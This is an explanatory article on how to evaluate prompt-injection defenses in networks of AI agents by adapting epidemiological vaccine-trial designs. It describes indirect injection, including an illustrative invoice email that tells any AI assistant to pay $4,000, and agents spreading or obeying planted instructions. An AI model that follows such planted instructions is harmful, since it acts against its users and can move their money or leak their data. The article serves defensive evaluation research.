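# Separating a model's own robustness from system-level defenses in multi-agent security evaluations

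## Why one attack success rate cannot show what stopped the attack

Multi-agent security evaluations measure how well networks of AI agents withstand attack. An AI agent here is a large language model connected to tools, so it can read email, search a database or make a payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact by messaging one another or changing a shared environment. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator agent receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialised agents.

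The attack here is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. This can work because language models receive both instructions and content as text and do not reliably tell them apart. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user asking an AI for help with a task and an attacker inserting a prompt in a website. Researchers call the attack indirect when the planted text is in outside material such as a web page, a file or an email.

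Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate per attempt in a public competition, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and 8,648 succeeded. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition.

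Studies define success differently. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and kept it out of its final reply to the user. Other evaluators count any harmful action, or count how many agents in a network took up the planted idea. The competition also tested one agent at a time, as was long the norm. *When Child Inherits* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks measured whether a single agent could be hijacked, and it studies how an injection then travels through a network.

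### Defenses inside the agent and around it

Developers can put a defense in the agent or in the system around it. An agent-level defense changes the agent itself, through a more robust model, extra training, or a protective prompt. An agent with this kind of defense is a hardened agent. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave it near-total immunity to ideas that spread from agent to agent. A network-level safeguard works outside the individual agent. Examples include a filter on messages, a rule that keeps one agent's context away from another, a gateway that refuses certain tool calls, and a quarantine for agents that behave oddly.

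*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides defenses more finely, into three levels. Model-level defenses alter the model in training, input-level defenses clean or restructure the text it reads, and system-level defenses enforce rules outside the model. Input-level defenses can belong to either the agent or the network. A reminder that restates the user's task after each document is part of how the agent works, while a separately trained filter could serve a whole network. A practical test is whether the defense stays with the agent when a developer moves the agent to another system.

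Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot assess a multi-agent system by testing each agent alone and adding up the results, because security in these systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. A network can also protect an agent that would fail on its own, in which case the network's good score is weak evidence of the agent's own robustness.

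### Three failures with the same score

An office team might have four agents: a mail agent that reads incoming messages, a coordinator that plans the work, a records agent that keeps the supplier files, and a payments agent that can transfer money. An attacker emails the team an apparent invoice containing a line that tells any AI assistant to pay $4,000 to a new account. The evaluators count the attack as successful if the payment goes through.

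The attack can fail because the mail agent treats the line as part of the email's content and doesn't act on it. It can also fail if the mail agent follows the line and asks the coordinator for the payment, but the coordinator leaves the request out of its plan. Or the request may reach the payments agent, which attempts the transfer, and a permission gateway refuses it because the account is not on an approved list. No money moves in any of these runs, so each counts as a zero in the attack success rate.

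| What stopped the payment | Agents compromised | Attack success | Same team without the gateway | Mail agent's model working alone, with payment access and no gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mail agent ignored the instruction | 0 of 4 | 0% | No payment | No payment |
| The coordinator did not pass it on | 1 of 4 | 0% | No payment | Payment |
| The gateway refused the transfer | 3 of 4 | 0% | Payment | Payment |

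The last two columns assume that each agent would behave the same way a second time. Real models vary from run to run, so an evaluation has to estimate probabilities from many runs, but the attack success rate still cannot show what stopped the attack. A company that reused the mail agent's model elsewhere because of the team's perfect score would be safe only if the model's own resistance had produced that score. A company that removed the gateway to save time could lose the money even though its agents had not changed.

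Counting compromised agents instead of payments helps somewhat, but an agent that read the instruction and ignored it still counts the same as one that never received it. The records agent is listed as uncompromised in every row of the table, but it never received the attack.

Published experiments include cases of each kind. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group chat of three agents in which one revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a six-agent coding team in two layouts. In the first, the infected agent could message every other agent. In the second, it could message only one other agent, which could reach the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the planted idea in the second layout, even though the models were the same. Some of that drop may come from the attack itself, because the researchers had developed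 their planted ideas on the first layout.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, come closest to asking what stopped each attack, though only for single agents. They planted false claims and instructions in material an agent needed for its task, such as a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute, and counted an attack as successful when a predefined harmful change appeared in the agent's actions or output. In a sample of runs without any added defense, attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against GLM-5 (11.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.2%). A language model labelled the records of those runs and marked open resistance in 25.1% of GLM-5's and 44.3% of Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the others showed no visible reaction to the planted text (61.5% and 43.4% of all sampled runs). That label is hard to interpret because the agent may have disregarded an instruction without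 writing anything about it, or may never have used the passage.

The same experiments show how easily a defense can be credited with stopping attacks that would have failed without it. With Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against a policy, 84.6% of attacks failed on average across five models, compared with 83.0% without any defense. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues traced, Progent blocked 5 of the 64 harmful calls that GLM-5 attempted and 3 of the 52 that Sonnet 4.5 attempted. The attacks generally used tools that the task required and changed only a value such as an amount, so a policy on tools could catch few of them.

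Peters-Gill and colleagues report the opposite case, in which a safeguard makes up for weak models. They tested networks in which an orchestrator delegates to specialised agents, with 949 injected tasks for each model and configuration. Their strongest protection builds on CaMeL, a design in which the part of an agent that plans its actions never reads untrusted text, and extends that separation to the messages between agents. With this protocol, all five models had an attack success rate of 0.0%. Without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0% for GPT-5.5. A buyer who saw only the protected scores could not tell GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's unprotected score does not prove general robustness, because stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might succeed.

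A model's attack success rate can also change a great deal when only its surroundings change, so no single rate measures the model's robustness. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment without safeguards, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

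### Dependent happenings

Epidemiologists had to deal with this problem more than a century ago. A vaccinated person may escape an infection because the vaccine worked, or because nobody nearby was infectious. Major Greenwood and Udny Yule, two British statisticians, studied typhoid vaccination among soldiers. In one of their data sets, which Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, reproduce, 56 of 10,378 vaccinated men and 272 of 8,936 unvaccinated men caught the disease. Vaccine efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two risks:

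VE = 1 − (56/10,378) / (272/8,936) ≈ 0.82

An efficacy of 82% accurately describes the vaccine only if both groups were exposed to the bacterium equally often. If the vaccinated men had lived in cleaner camps, the figure would have included the effect of the camps. Greenwood and Yule stated this condition in 1915. *Direct and indirect effects in vaccine efficacy and effectiveness* later made it stricter by defining a vaccine's direct effect as the protection it gives against a specific amount of exposure. Comparable exposure in the two groups is not enough to define that effect.

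Vaccination also changes how much infection people encounter, so equal exposure does not remove every difficulty. In 1916, the malaria researcher Ronald Ross wrote of "dependent happenings", events such as infections whose frequency depends on how many individuals they have already affected. The resulting problem in a trial is now called interference, meaning that one individual's outcome depends on the treatment given to another.

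Ordinary trials assume no interference, meaning that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This is usually reasonable. One patient's blood-pressure tablet does not change another patient's blood pressure, so the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the drug. Vaccinating some people, however, also affects the untreated group, whose members then have fewer infectious neighbours. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) observes that vaccine studies often assume no interference even though it is likely in many studies of infectious disease.

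Suppose that, with no hardening, a malicious request compromises three of the office team's four agents before the gateway stops it. The developers then harden only the mail agent, which resists the next malicious email, so no agent is compromised. Comparing the hardened agent with the three unhardened ones in the new network would show no benefit from hardening, but comparing the new network with the old one would show that hardening one agent prevented three compromises.

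Agents can also affect one another in less obvious ways. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) let groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget over 30 rounds, then gave them an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted more than those of copies that received the same briefings but held no discussion. The researchers therefore count each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

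Epidemiologists addressed this problem by changing the comparison. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) traces the approach to work by Claudio Struchiner, Elizabeth Halloran and colleagues in 1990 and 1991. Their designs compare a population in which some people receive the vaccine with a separate population in which nobody does. Comparing the vaccinated, the unvaccinated and everyone together, within and between the two populations, gives the direct, indirect, total and overall effects of the vaccine. In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Halloran added two-stage randomization, which randomizes whole groups first and then the individuals within them. According to *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026), both epidemiologists and economists now use this design widely.

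### How far the method has reached AI agents

Researchers on AI agents have borrowed heavily from epidemiology, mostly its models of spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies measured attack success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent to get reproduction numbers, the average number of further agents that each infected agent infects. The results are 2.0 for the most resistant model tested and 4.2 for a highly compliant one. These projections assume a uniform network. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a similar product, in which one factor is the probability that an agent both follows a malicious message and passes it on. That factor combines two behaviors that a defender would want to know about separately. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) even models "vaccinated agents" and includes a parameter for vaccine efficacy.

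Some experiments do separate the steps of an attack. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) measures separately whether an agent accepts an injection and whether it then takes the harmful action. For the second measurement, the experimenters placed the poisoned content in the agent's files wherever acceptance was uncertain, which holds exposure fixed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) follows an attack through documents that people's assistants read and write. Depending on the model, an uninfected assistant encountered infected content in 18% to 55% of its readings, and when it did, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time. However, all assistants in a run used the same model, so the experiment could not compare hardened and unhardened agents within a network.

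*Cowpox* (2025) comes closest to varying vaccine coverage, with 0 to 16 protective agents in a network. These agents also spread a cure to the others, so they are more like people given a live vaccine that passes from person to person than people given an ordinary one. Halloran and colleagues call this kind of vaccine a "contagious treatment" and list it among the complications in measuring efficacy.

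No published study appears to have estimated all four effects on a network of language-model agents. Such a study would need partly hardened networks and separate networks with no hardening, and it would have to report results for hardened and unhardened agents separately. It would also have to keep network-level safeguards constant or switch them on and off as a separate treatment. Applying vaccine study designs to agent networks is therefore a proposal that combines two literatures, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Unlike Greenwood and Yule, experimenters working with agents can log every message and so check which agents the attack reached.

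## The four vaccine effects, translated to agent networks

The vaccine study designs of Struchiner, Halloran and colleagues compare a partly vaccinated population (A) with an unvaccinated one (B). The populations should be alike and should not infect each other. Halloran and colleagues suggest neighbouring villages, different cities or separate child-care centers, and warn that contact between the populations can bias the results.

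With AI agents, population A is a set of partly hardened networks and population B is a set of networks with no hardening. Evaluators can match these sets more closely than they could match two towns, because they can give both the same roles, tasks, attacks and network-level safeguards, and change only the hardening. To keep the sets separate, they have to make sure no network shares a memory, inbox or document store with another.

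### Four comparisons

In epidemiology, a group's attack rate, written here as r, is the share of the group that becomes infected during a study. For agents, r is the share that the attack compromises. The designs use separate rates for hardened agents in population A, unhardened agents in population A, and population B. Each effect is one minus a ratio of two rates, like the vaccine efficacy that Greenwood and Yule calculated.

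| Effect | Groups compared | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hardened and unhardened agents in the same partly hardened networks | 1 − r(A, hardened) / r(A, unhardened) |
| Indirect | Unhardened agents in partly hardened networks and agents in networks with no hardening | 1 − r(A, unhardened) / r(B) |
| Total | Hardened agents in partly hardened networks and agents in networks with no hardening | 1 − r(A, hardened) / r(B) |
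| Overall | All agents in partly hardened networks and all agents in networks with no hardening | 1 − r(A, everyone) / r(B) |

A value of 0% means the two groups fared equally, and a negative value means the group listed first did worse. Only the direct effect can be calculated from population A alone.

The direct effect can also combine the effect of the defense itself with differences in exposure, because hardened and unhardened agents in one network may receive different numbers of malicious messages. The susceptibility effect is a separate quantity that compares agents at equal exposure.

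### A worked example

Suppose evaluators build 40 networks of ten agents each. They harden five randomly chosen agents in each of 20 networks and none in the other 20. They run the same attack on every network and count an agent as compromised if it carries out the injected instruction. The attack compromises 10 of the 100 hardened agents (10%), 25 of the 100 unhardened agents that work alongside them (25%), and 100 of the 200 agents in the networks with no hardening (50%). The average attack rate in the partly hardened networks is 17.5%.

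- Direct effect: 1 − 10/25 = 60%
- Indirect effect: 1 − 25/50 = 50%
- Total effect: 1 − 10/50 = 80%
- Overall effect: 1 − 17.5/50 = 65%

The direct and indirect effects add up to 110%, so the total effect is clearly not their sum. On this scale the remaining risks multiply:

r(A, hardened) / r(B) = [r(A, hardened) / r(A, unhardened)] × [r(A, unhardened) / r(B)]

The rate for unhardened agents in population A cancels out on the right. Because each ratio is one minus an effect, this gives:

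(1 − total) = (1 − direct) × (1 − indirect)

In the example, 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.5. Working in a partly hardened network halves an unhardened agent's risk, and a hardened agent in that network has 40% of the remaining risk. The identity holds for any three rates with nonzero denominators, so it can't be used to check whether a study was well designed. It doesn't apply when hardening some agents reduces the rate among unhardened agents to zero. This happens in the office team with a hardened mail agent, where the direct effect is undefined because its denominator is zero.

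The overall effect is an average of the total and indirect effects, weighted by coverage. In the example, half the agents have a total effect of 80% and half have an indirect effect of 50%, so the overall effect is 65%. Halloran and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate the overall effect without knowing who received the vaccine. A company could likewise compare its networks with and without a hardening program, even if it never recorded which agents it had hardened. It would learn how much the program helped, but not how the benefit was divided between hardened and unhardened agents.

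The choice of effect also changes how many compromises a defense appears to have prevented. In *Causal Estimands for Infectious Disease Count Outcomes*, Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in studies of deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines. Some studies simulated a country's epidemic without vaccination and compared the simulated deaths with the estimated number under the actual campaign. Others multiplied the difference in death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people by the number of vaccinated people. Both reported "vaccine-averted deaths", but only the simulations included deaths prevented by reduced transmission.

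In the agent example, multiplying the 15-point difference within the partly hardened networks by the 100 hardened agents gives 15 compromises prevented. Comparing the two sets of networks gives 65, because the attack compromised 35 of 200 agents in the partly hardened set and 100 of 200 in the other. Jia and colleagues used an epidemic model to show that the first method gives a lower bound on the number prevented when transmission, fatality and vaccine efficacy stay constant. It may not if transmission or fatality increases over time.

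### The effects as averages of potential outcomes

The formulas above describe what happened in one study. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran defined the quantities that such a study tries to estimate. They used potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each possible treatment. In an ordinary drug trial, each participant has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it. Under interference, an agent's outcome can also depend on which other agents are hardened, so each agent has one potential outcome for every pattern of hardening in the network. There are 16 patterns in a network of four agents and 1,024 in a network of ten.

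Hudgens and Halloran kept the problem manageable by assuming partial interference. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that under this assumption, people can affect others in their own group but not people in other groups. Without it, an agent's outcome would depend on the hardening of every agent in the experiment.

In the office team from the earlier example, the mail agent, the coordinator and the payments agent each act on the fraudulent request if it reaches them, unless they are hardened. The table counts compromised agents, not lost money, and assumes that hardening never fails. A 1 means that the attack would compromise the agent.

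| Agent hardened | Mail | Coordinator | Payments | Records | Agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Payments | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |

With real agents, each entry would be a probability.

To get from such a table to an effect, Hudgens and Halloran take averages. They average each individual's outcomes over the possible patterns, giving each pattern the probability with which the experimenters would choose it. They then average over the individuals in a group, and finally over groups. The result is written ȳ(1; α) for treated individuals and ȳ(0; α) for untreated ones, where α is the coverage. The average over everyone is ȳ(α). Halloran (2017), in *Estimating Vaccine Effects from Large, Routinely Collected Data*, gives the four effects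 as differences between these averages:

- Direct effect: DE(α) = ȳ(0; α) − ȳ(1; α)
- Indirect effect: IE(α, α′) = ȳ(0; α) − ȳ(0; α′)
- Total effect: TE(α, α′) = ȳ(0; α) − ȳ(1; α′)
- Overall effect: OE(α, α′) = ȳ(α) − ȳ(α′)

Here α is the coverage in the comparison group, usually zero, and α′ is the coverage under study. The direct effect involves a single coverage level. The direct effect at α′ and the indirect effect both contain ȳ(0; α′), once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels when they are added:

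TE(α, α′) = DE(α′) + IE(α, α′)

On the difference scale, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In the 40 networks, the direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25, so the total effect is 40. The overall effect is 32.5 points.

Suppose the developers harden one agent in the office team, picked at random. The four possible choices leave 12 unhardened positions in total, and the attack compromises 6 of them, or 50%. It never compromises the hardened agent, and it compromises 75% of agents when no agent is hardened. The direct effect is therefore 50 points (50 − 0), the indirect effect 25 (75 − 50) and the total effect 75 (75 − 0).

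The 25 points measure what the unhardened agents gained, and the formula adds the same figure to the hardened agent's total. This doesn't mean that 25 of the hardened agent's 75 points came from its neighbours' protection, because when the developers harden only one agent, it has no hardened neighbours.

Jia and colleagues show that the total effect can also be split into the direct effect at the lower coverage and the indirect effect on vaccinated people. For the office team, this split attributes 75 points to hardening an agent in an otherwise unhardened network and zero to further protection from neighbours. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so an evaluator who reports that some percentage of a hardened agent's safety "came from the network" needs to state which split they used.

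In small networks, the direct comparison can change an agent's surroundings as well as its own defense. If developers always harden exactly one agent out of four, the hardened agent has no hardened neighbours, while each unhardened agent has one. This difference hardly matters in a town of thousands. Jia and colleagues note that two competing versions of the definitions give the same effects in large groups, and the related paper *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* assumes large groups, but agent networks are often much smaller. Developers can remove the imbalance on average by using a separate random draw to decide whether to harden each agent, because an agent's own status then carries no information about the others'.

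### Every effect depends on coverage and on which agents are hardened

The symbol α appears in every formula because none of the effects is a fixed property of a vaccine or a defense. Halloran illustrates this with a 2014 study of rotavirus vaccination by Panozzo and colleagues, who used insurance records of American infants. Coverage with at least one dose rose from 51% in 2007 to 86% in 2010. The researchers estimated the direct effect by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants in each of those years. For the other effects, they compared each year's infants with 277,900 infants from 2001 to 2005, before the vaccine was available. The table gives the estimated reduction in hospital admissions for rotavirus.

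| Year | Direct | Indirect | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 87% | 14% | 91% | 40% |
| 2008 | 87% | 44% | 92% | 75% |
| 2009 | 92% | 40% | 95% | 83% |
| 2010 | 90% | 82% | 98% | 96% |

The direct effect hardly changed, while the overall effect more than doubled. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed most of what the program achieved after 2007. The early indirect effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −14% to 36%. Halloran also cautions that each estimate compares a single year with a single baseline period, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

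How developers choose which agents to protect also matters. Hardening any one agent in the office team gives 25% coverage, but the number of compromised agents falls from three to zero if they harden the mail agent and stays at three if they harden the records agent. Choosing at random would prevent 1.5 compromises on average.

Halloran and colleagues make the same point about vaccines, which generally have a greater effect when given to groups with high transmission. If schoolchildren spread most of an infection, a program may have to vaccinate them to protect younger children. A statement such as "hardening reduced compromise by 65%" is therefore incomplete. The full result in the 40-network example is that hardening half the agents at random reduced average compromise by 65% compared with hardening none.

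### Cholera in Matlab

A trial in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, shows how much vaccine coverage can matter to unvaccinated people. *Herd protection of unvaccinated adults by oral cholera vaccines in rural Bangladesh* describes the original design. In 1985, researchers individually randomized children aged 2 to 15 and non-pregnant women over 15 to one of two killed oral cholera vaccines or a placebo. The regimen was three doses, and 89,596 people took at least one. This design measures the direct effect because vaccinated people and placebo recipients live side by side.

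Twenty years later, *Herd immunity conferred by killed oral cholera vaccines in Bangladesh* (2005) used the first year of the same data to look for indirect protection. Coverage of the eligible population ranged from 4% to 65% between neighbourhoods. According to *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection*, such differences can arise by chance in the randomization or because participation varies by place. The analysis included 6,423 *baris*, clusters of households related through the male line, and the neighbourhoods were built around these. Researchers believe most cholera transmission happens within a *bari*.

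Among placebo recipients, 7.01 per 1,000 caught cholera in the fifth of the population with the lowest vaccine coverage, compared with 1.47 per 1,000 in the fifth with the highest. Unvaccinated people thus had a 79% lower risk where more of their neighbours were vaccinated. Vaccination itself had an efficacy of 55% (95% confidence interval 41% to 66%) after adjustment for neighbourhood coverage. At that efficacy, vaccinating people in low-coverage neighbourhoods would have prevented about 3.9 cases per 1,000, which is less than the difference of 5.5 per 1,000 between placebo recipients in low- and high-coverage neighbourhoods.

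The vaccine's apparent efficacy, calculated by comparing vaccinated people with nearby placebo recipients, also fell as coverage rose. In the neighbourhoods with the highest coverage, even a perfect vaccine could have prevented at most 1.47 cases per 1,000 relative to placebo recipients.

The evidence for the direct effect is stronger than for the indirect effect. The researchers assigned the vaccine at random, but coverage in each neighbourhood also depended on how many people joined the trial. Places where people readily joined may have differed in other ways that affect cholera, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. Every neighbourhood also had some vaccinated people, so the study compared different levels of coverage and had no true population B.

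Evaluators of agents can avoid both weaknesses by setting each network's coverage themselves and including networks with zero coverage. Testing several coverage levels would also show whether the benefit grows steadily or only appears once most agents are hardened.

### Typhoid in Kolkata

*Re-evaluating herd protection by Vi typhoid vaccine in a cluster randomized trial* (Ali, Sur and colleagues, 2019) describes and reanalyses a trial in the slums of Kolkata that Sur and colleagues first reported in 2009. The researchers divided an area with 62,756 residents into 80 neighbourhood clusters. In 40 randomly chosen clusters, they offered everyone aged two or over a typhoid vaccine called Vi. In the other 40, they offered a hepatitis A vaccine. About 60% of residents in each group accepted. Neither participants nor observers knew which vaccine a cluster had received. For the next two years, clinics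 and hospitals tested people with fever for typhoid.

| Residents compared | Typhoid cases per 1,000 person-years, Vi clusters | Hepatitis A clusters | Estimated protection (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine recipients | 0.93 | 2.65 | Total: 61% (41–75%) |
| People not vaccinated | 0.70 | 1.28 | Indirect: 44% (2–69%) |
| All residents | 0.84 | 2.10 | Overall: 57% (37–71%) |

The estimates differ slightly from those calculated from the rates alone because Ali and colleagues adjusted for differences between the clusters. These data provide strong evidence for total and overall protection. Indirect protection is less certain because the estimate rests on 47 cases and its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

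In the Vi clusters, vaccinated residents caught typhoid at a rate of 0.93, a third higher than the 0.70 among their unvaccinated neighbours. The people who came forward for vaccination must have been at higher risk to begin with, because in the hepatitis A clusters, people who accepted the vaccine also had about twice the typhoid rate of people who did not, although that vaccine should not affect typhoid risk. Looking only at the Vi clusters could have wrongly suggested that the Vi vaccine caused typhoid.

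This is why the researchers gave the control clusters a vaccine instead of nothing. People who took the hepatitis A vaccine would probably have accepted Vi, so they were the right comparison for Vi recipients. Recipients had 2.07 times the typhoid rate of non-recipients in the hepatitis A clusters and 1.33 times the rate in the Vi clusters, which gives a rough estimate that Vi's direct effect reduced recipients' risk by about 36%. This estimate assumes that indirect protection lowered risk by the same proportion in recipients and non-recipients, and it depends on only 16 cases among unvaccinated residents of the Vi clusters.

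The problem does not arise in a textbook example from *Beyond Protective Efficacy* (Halloran, 2017), in which 700 of 1,000 people receive a control vaccine. In that example, 85% of both recipients and non-recipients get the disease, because only chance determined who received the vaccine.

Developers' choices about which agents to harden can bias comparisons, much as volunteering does in vaccine studies. They are likely to harden the agents that read outside email and web pages, which are also the agents that attackers reach first. A hardened mail agent could therefore be compromised more often than an unhardened records agent, even if the defense works well. Comparing hardened mail agents with mail agents in networks that have no hardening would remove this bias.

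Evaluators can also use an equivalent of the control vaccine. If the defense is a protective prompt, they can give a neutral prompt of the same length to agents in the control networks that hold the same positions as the protected agents. This identifies the right agents to compare and separates the effect of the warning from the effect of adding text, which could itself change how an agent behaves.

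The Kolkata clusters bordered one another in a densely populated area, so infection probably entered them from outside. Ali and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by analysing only the households farthest from each cluster's edge. In the innermost quarter of households, total protection rose to 82% and overall protection to 66%. They expected such a rise if outside infection had hidden some of the benefit. Indirect protection did not follow this pattern, at −14%, but that estimate is based on ten cases and has a confidence interval from −298% to 68%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish a statistical difference between the inner households and the whole clusters.

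### When good hardening looks weak

An influenza program in Tecumseh, Michigan, shows how much the measured effects can differ. Just before the 1968 epidemic, researchers vaccinated 85% of the town's school-age children. Halloran and colleagues calculate that vaccinated children had only 20% less illness than unvaccinated children in the town. A researcher who had studied only these children would have found the program disappointing. But 14% of Tecumseh's residents fell ill during the epidemic, compared with 42% in neighbouring Adrian, which had no program. That is an overall effectiveness of 67%, although with only one town in each group, something other than the vaccine could account for part of the difference.

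The same happened in the office team, where hardening the mail agent also protected its comparison group. How much this distorts the result depends partly on whether the direct effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose the developers in the 40-network example raise coverage until the attack compromises 2% of hardened agents and 5% of unhardened ones. As a ratio, the direct effect is still 60%, just as the rotavirus vaccine's stayed near 90%. As a difference, it has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 3. With 100 agents in each group, 2 compromises against 5 could easily be chance, and the evaluators might report that hardening made no detectable difference. The total effect, which compares hardened agents with the 50% rate in networks with no hardening, would be 96%.

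The ratio can also fall if the attack has a route that the defense does not cover. Suppose that a corrupted tool compromises 4% of agents whether they are hardened or not. At 50% coverage, messages from other agents compromise another 6% of hardened agents and 21% of unhardened ones. The total rates are then 10% and 25%, so the direct effect is 60%, as before. If higher coverage cuts compromises through messages to a sixth, the total rates become 5% and 7.5%, and the direct effect drops to 33%. The hardening appears about half as effective in the within-network comparison, even though it works as well against messages as it did before and the network is much safer.

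Comparisons within a network can also overstate a defense's benefit. If attacks that fail against hardened agents end up at unhardened ones, compromise rates might be 20% for hardened agents and 60% for unhardened agents, compared with 50% in networks with no hardening. The direct effect would be 67%, the indirect effect −20% and the overall effect 20%. Among 200 agents, half of them hardened, the within-network comparison would imply that hardening prevented 40 compromises, when the true reduction was 20.

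Evaluators can guard against both errors by publishing the three attack rates, the number of agents used to calculate each rate, the coverage, and the rule for choosing which agents to harden. Readers can then calculate all four effects on either scale. They can't do this from a single percentage for "the effect of hardening", even if it was calculated correctly.

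## Susceptibility, exposure and onward transmission

The direct effect measures how well hardening makes an agent resist attack only if hardened and unhardened agents meet the attack equally often. Halloran and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented trial of 10,000 people, half of them vaccinated. The vaccine halves the chance of infection at each exposure, but the participants know who received it, and the vaccinated people double their contacts. They meet the infection 2,000 times and the unvaccinated people 1,000 times. In each group, 100 people become infected, so the direct effect is zero. Counting infections per exposure gives the right answer:

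1 − (100/2,000) / (100/1,000) = 50%

Hardening could also change an agent's exposure. A protective prompt might lead an agent to open more documents to check a suspicious claim, or to stop opening attachments. The direct effect would then combine changes in the agent's resistance with changes in what it reads. This combined effect is useful to a company that plans to keep the agent in its current network, but not to one that wants to move it to another.

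Halloran and colleagues write the rate of infection as a product of three factors: how often a person makes contacts, how likely a contact is to be infectious, and how likely an infectious contact is to transmit the infection. For an agent, these correspond to the number of messages and documents it reads, the share that carry the attack, and the share of those that compromise the agent. Only the last factor describes the agent's resistance. The share that carry the attack depends on how many other agents are already compromised, so it changes with coverage, network layout and any filters between agents.

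### Four transmission probabilities

To separate resistance from exposure, epidemiologists use the transmission probability, the chance that one contact between an infectious source and a susceptible recipient passes on the infection. It can depend on both parties, so it is written p(source, recipient), with 1 for a vaccinated person or hardened agent and 0 for an unvaccinated or unhardened one. Halloran and colleagues give invented data for a whooping cough vaccine:

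| Source | Recipient | Exposures | Infections | Transmission probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | Unvaccinated | 800 | 88 | p(0,0) = 11% |
| Unvaccinated | Vaccinated | 800 | 44 | p(0,1) = 5.5% |
| Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | 200 | 12 | p(1,0) = 6% |
| Vaccinated | Vaccinated | 200 | 6 | p(1,1) = 3% |

Three effects follow from these probabilities:

- Susceptibility effect: 1 − p(0,1)/p(0,0) = 1 − 5.5/11 = 50%
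- Infectiousness effect: 1 − p(1,0)/p(0,0) = 1 − 6/11 = 45%
- Combined effect: 1 − p(1,1)/p(0,0) = 1 − 3/11 = 73%

Some vaccinated people still catch the infection. The infectiousness effect is the reduction in how often they pass it on, compared with infected people who were not vaccinated. Researchers can generally estimate this effect only if they know who had contact with whom, because a list of who fell ill does not show who infected them.

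In this example the remaining risks multiply (0.50 × 0.545 = 0.27), because the vaccine halves a recipient's risk whether or not the source is vaccinated. The risks may not multiply for agents. A compromised hardened agent might rewrite a malicious request as a summary that lacks the warning signs another hardened agent looks for. In that case, p(1,1) would be higher than the two separate effects would imply. Evaluators therefore need to measure all four probabilities.

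Evaluators also need to define what counts as a contact. In a whooping cough trial from the 1930s that Halloran and colleagues describe, 52 vaccinated children and 348 children in the control group caught the disease. Adjusted for each group's time at risk, the vaccine's efficacy was 85%. Among children exposed to a case in their household, 29 of 83 vaccinated and 143 of 160 unvaccinated caught it, and efficacy was 61%. The household figure counts the whole period of living with a sick person as one contact. An evaluator of agents could similarly count one message, one document or an entire session with a compromised partner as a contact, and could expect different results from each.

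### When randomization gives the wrong sign

Random assignment makes hardened and unhardened agents alike at the start of an experiment, but it does not guarantee equal exposure once an attack begins to spread. Eck, Morozova and Crawford (2018), in *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention*, proved that the direct effect in a randomized trial can have the wrong sign, so that a vaccine that protects people appears to harm them.

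Their proof uses a standard model of an outbreak in a small group. Leaving out individual differences, the risk that person j becomes infected at a given moment is proportional to:

e^(β·xⱼ) × (α + sum of e^(γ·xₖ) over everyone k already infected)

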